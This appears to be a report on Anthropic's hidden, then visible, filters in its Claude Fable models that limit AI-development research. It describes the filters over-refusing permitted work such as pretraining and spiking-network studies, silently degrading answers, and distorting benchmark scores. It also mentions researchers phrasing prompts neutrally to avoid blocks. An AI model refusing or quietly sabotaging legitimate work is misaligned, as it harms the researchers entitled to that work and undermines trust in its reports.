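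Frontier development is also hard to separate from research in general. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* warns that its boundary with safety research is extremely blurry and that no automatic filter will draw it perfectly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, one of the critics quoted by Goldman, objected more broadly that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase its power over them.

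Anthropic apologised and reversed the hidden part of the policy within about a day of the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new rules. When Fable flags a request, users now see a notice, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said it chose hidden limits because they could be narrower. A visible filter has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms. This is still an improvement for researchers, since they can work around a refusal they know about.

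Reports conflict on how the filters behaved in practice. In a forum discussion that summer, one researcher complained that Fable blocked anything involving pretraining, even for toy models, and some work on unusual architectures. The researcher later remembered trying only a few prompts, and thought something earlier in a long conversation might have triggered the filter. Another had used about two million tokens on similar work, including a custom architecture and small models such as GPT-2, without being blocked, but had taken care to keep the wording neutral. A third triggered a filter when Fable wrote about spiking neural networks, and suspected that the filter had mistaken the subject for biology.

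A few anecdotes can't establish how often this happened, but they are consistent with a filter that reacts to wording and context. Two people doing the same research could therefore have quite different experiences. Another participant said the cybersecurity filters were a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems.

Filters can also distort independent measurements of a model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones it refused. When the testers counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. Neither score measures what the underlying model can do by itself.

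Anthropic has since made some filters more precise. With Fable 5.1, its cybersecurity filters intervened about 60% less per session for users of its coding tool, and it let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. It also reduced false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions by 85%. But it stopped new API accounts from editing Claude's side of a conversation while keeping the record of its earlier reasoning. This makes distillation harder, and may also hinder outsiders' tests of how Claude reacts to an altered history.

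The announcement of Fable 5.1 mentions no change to the limits on AI development. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the safeguards in Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, as covering cybersecurity and biology. We found no statement that Anthropic had dropped the limits on AI development. Cyberdefenders and life scientists can apply for versions with fewer restrictions, but we found no similar programme for people who study how AI models work.
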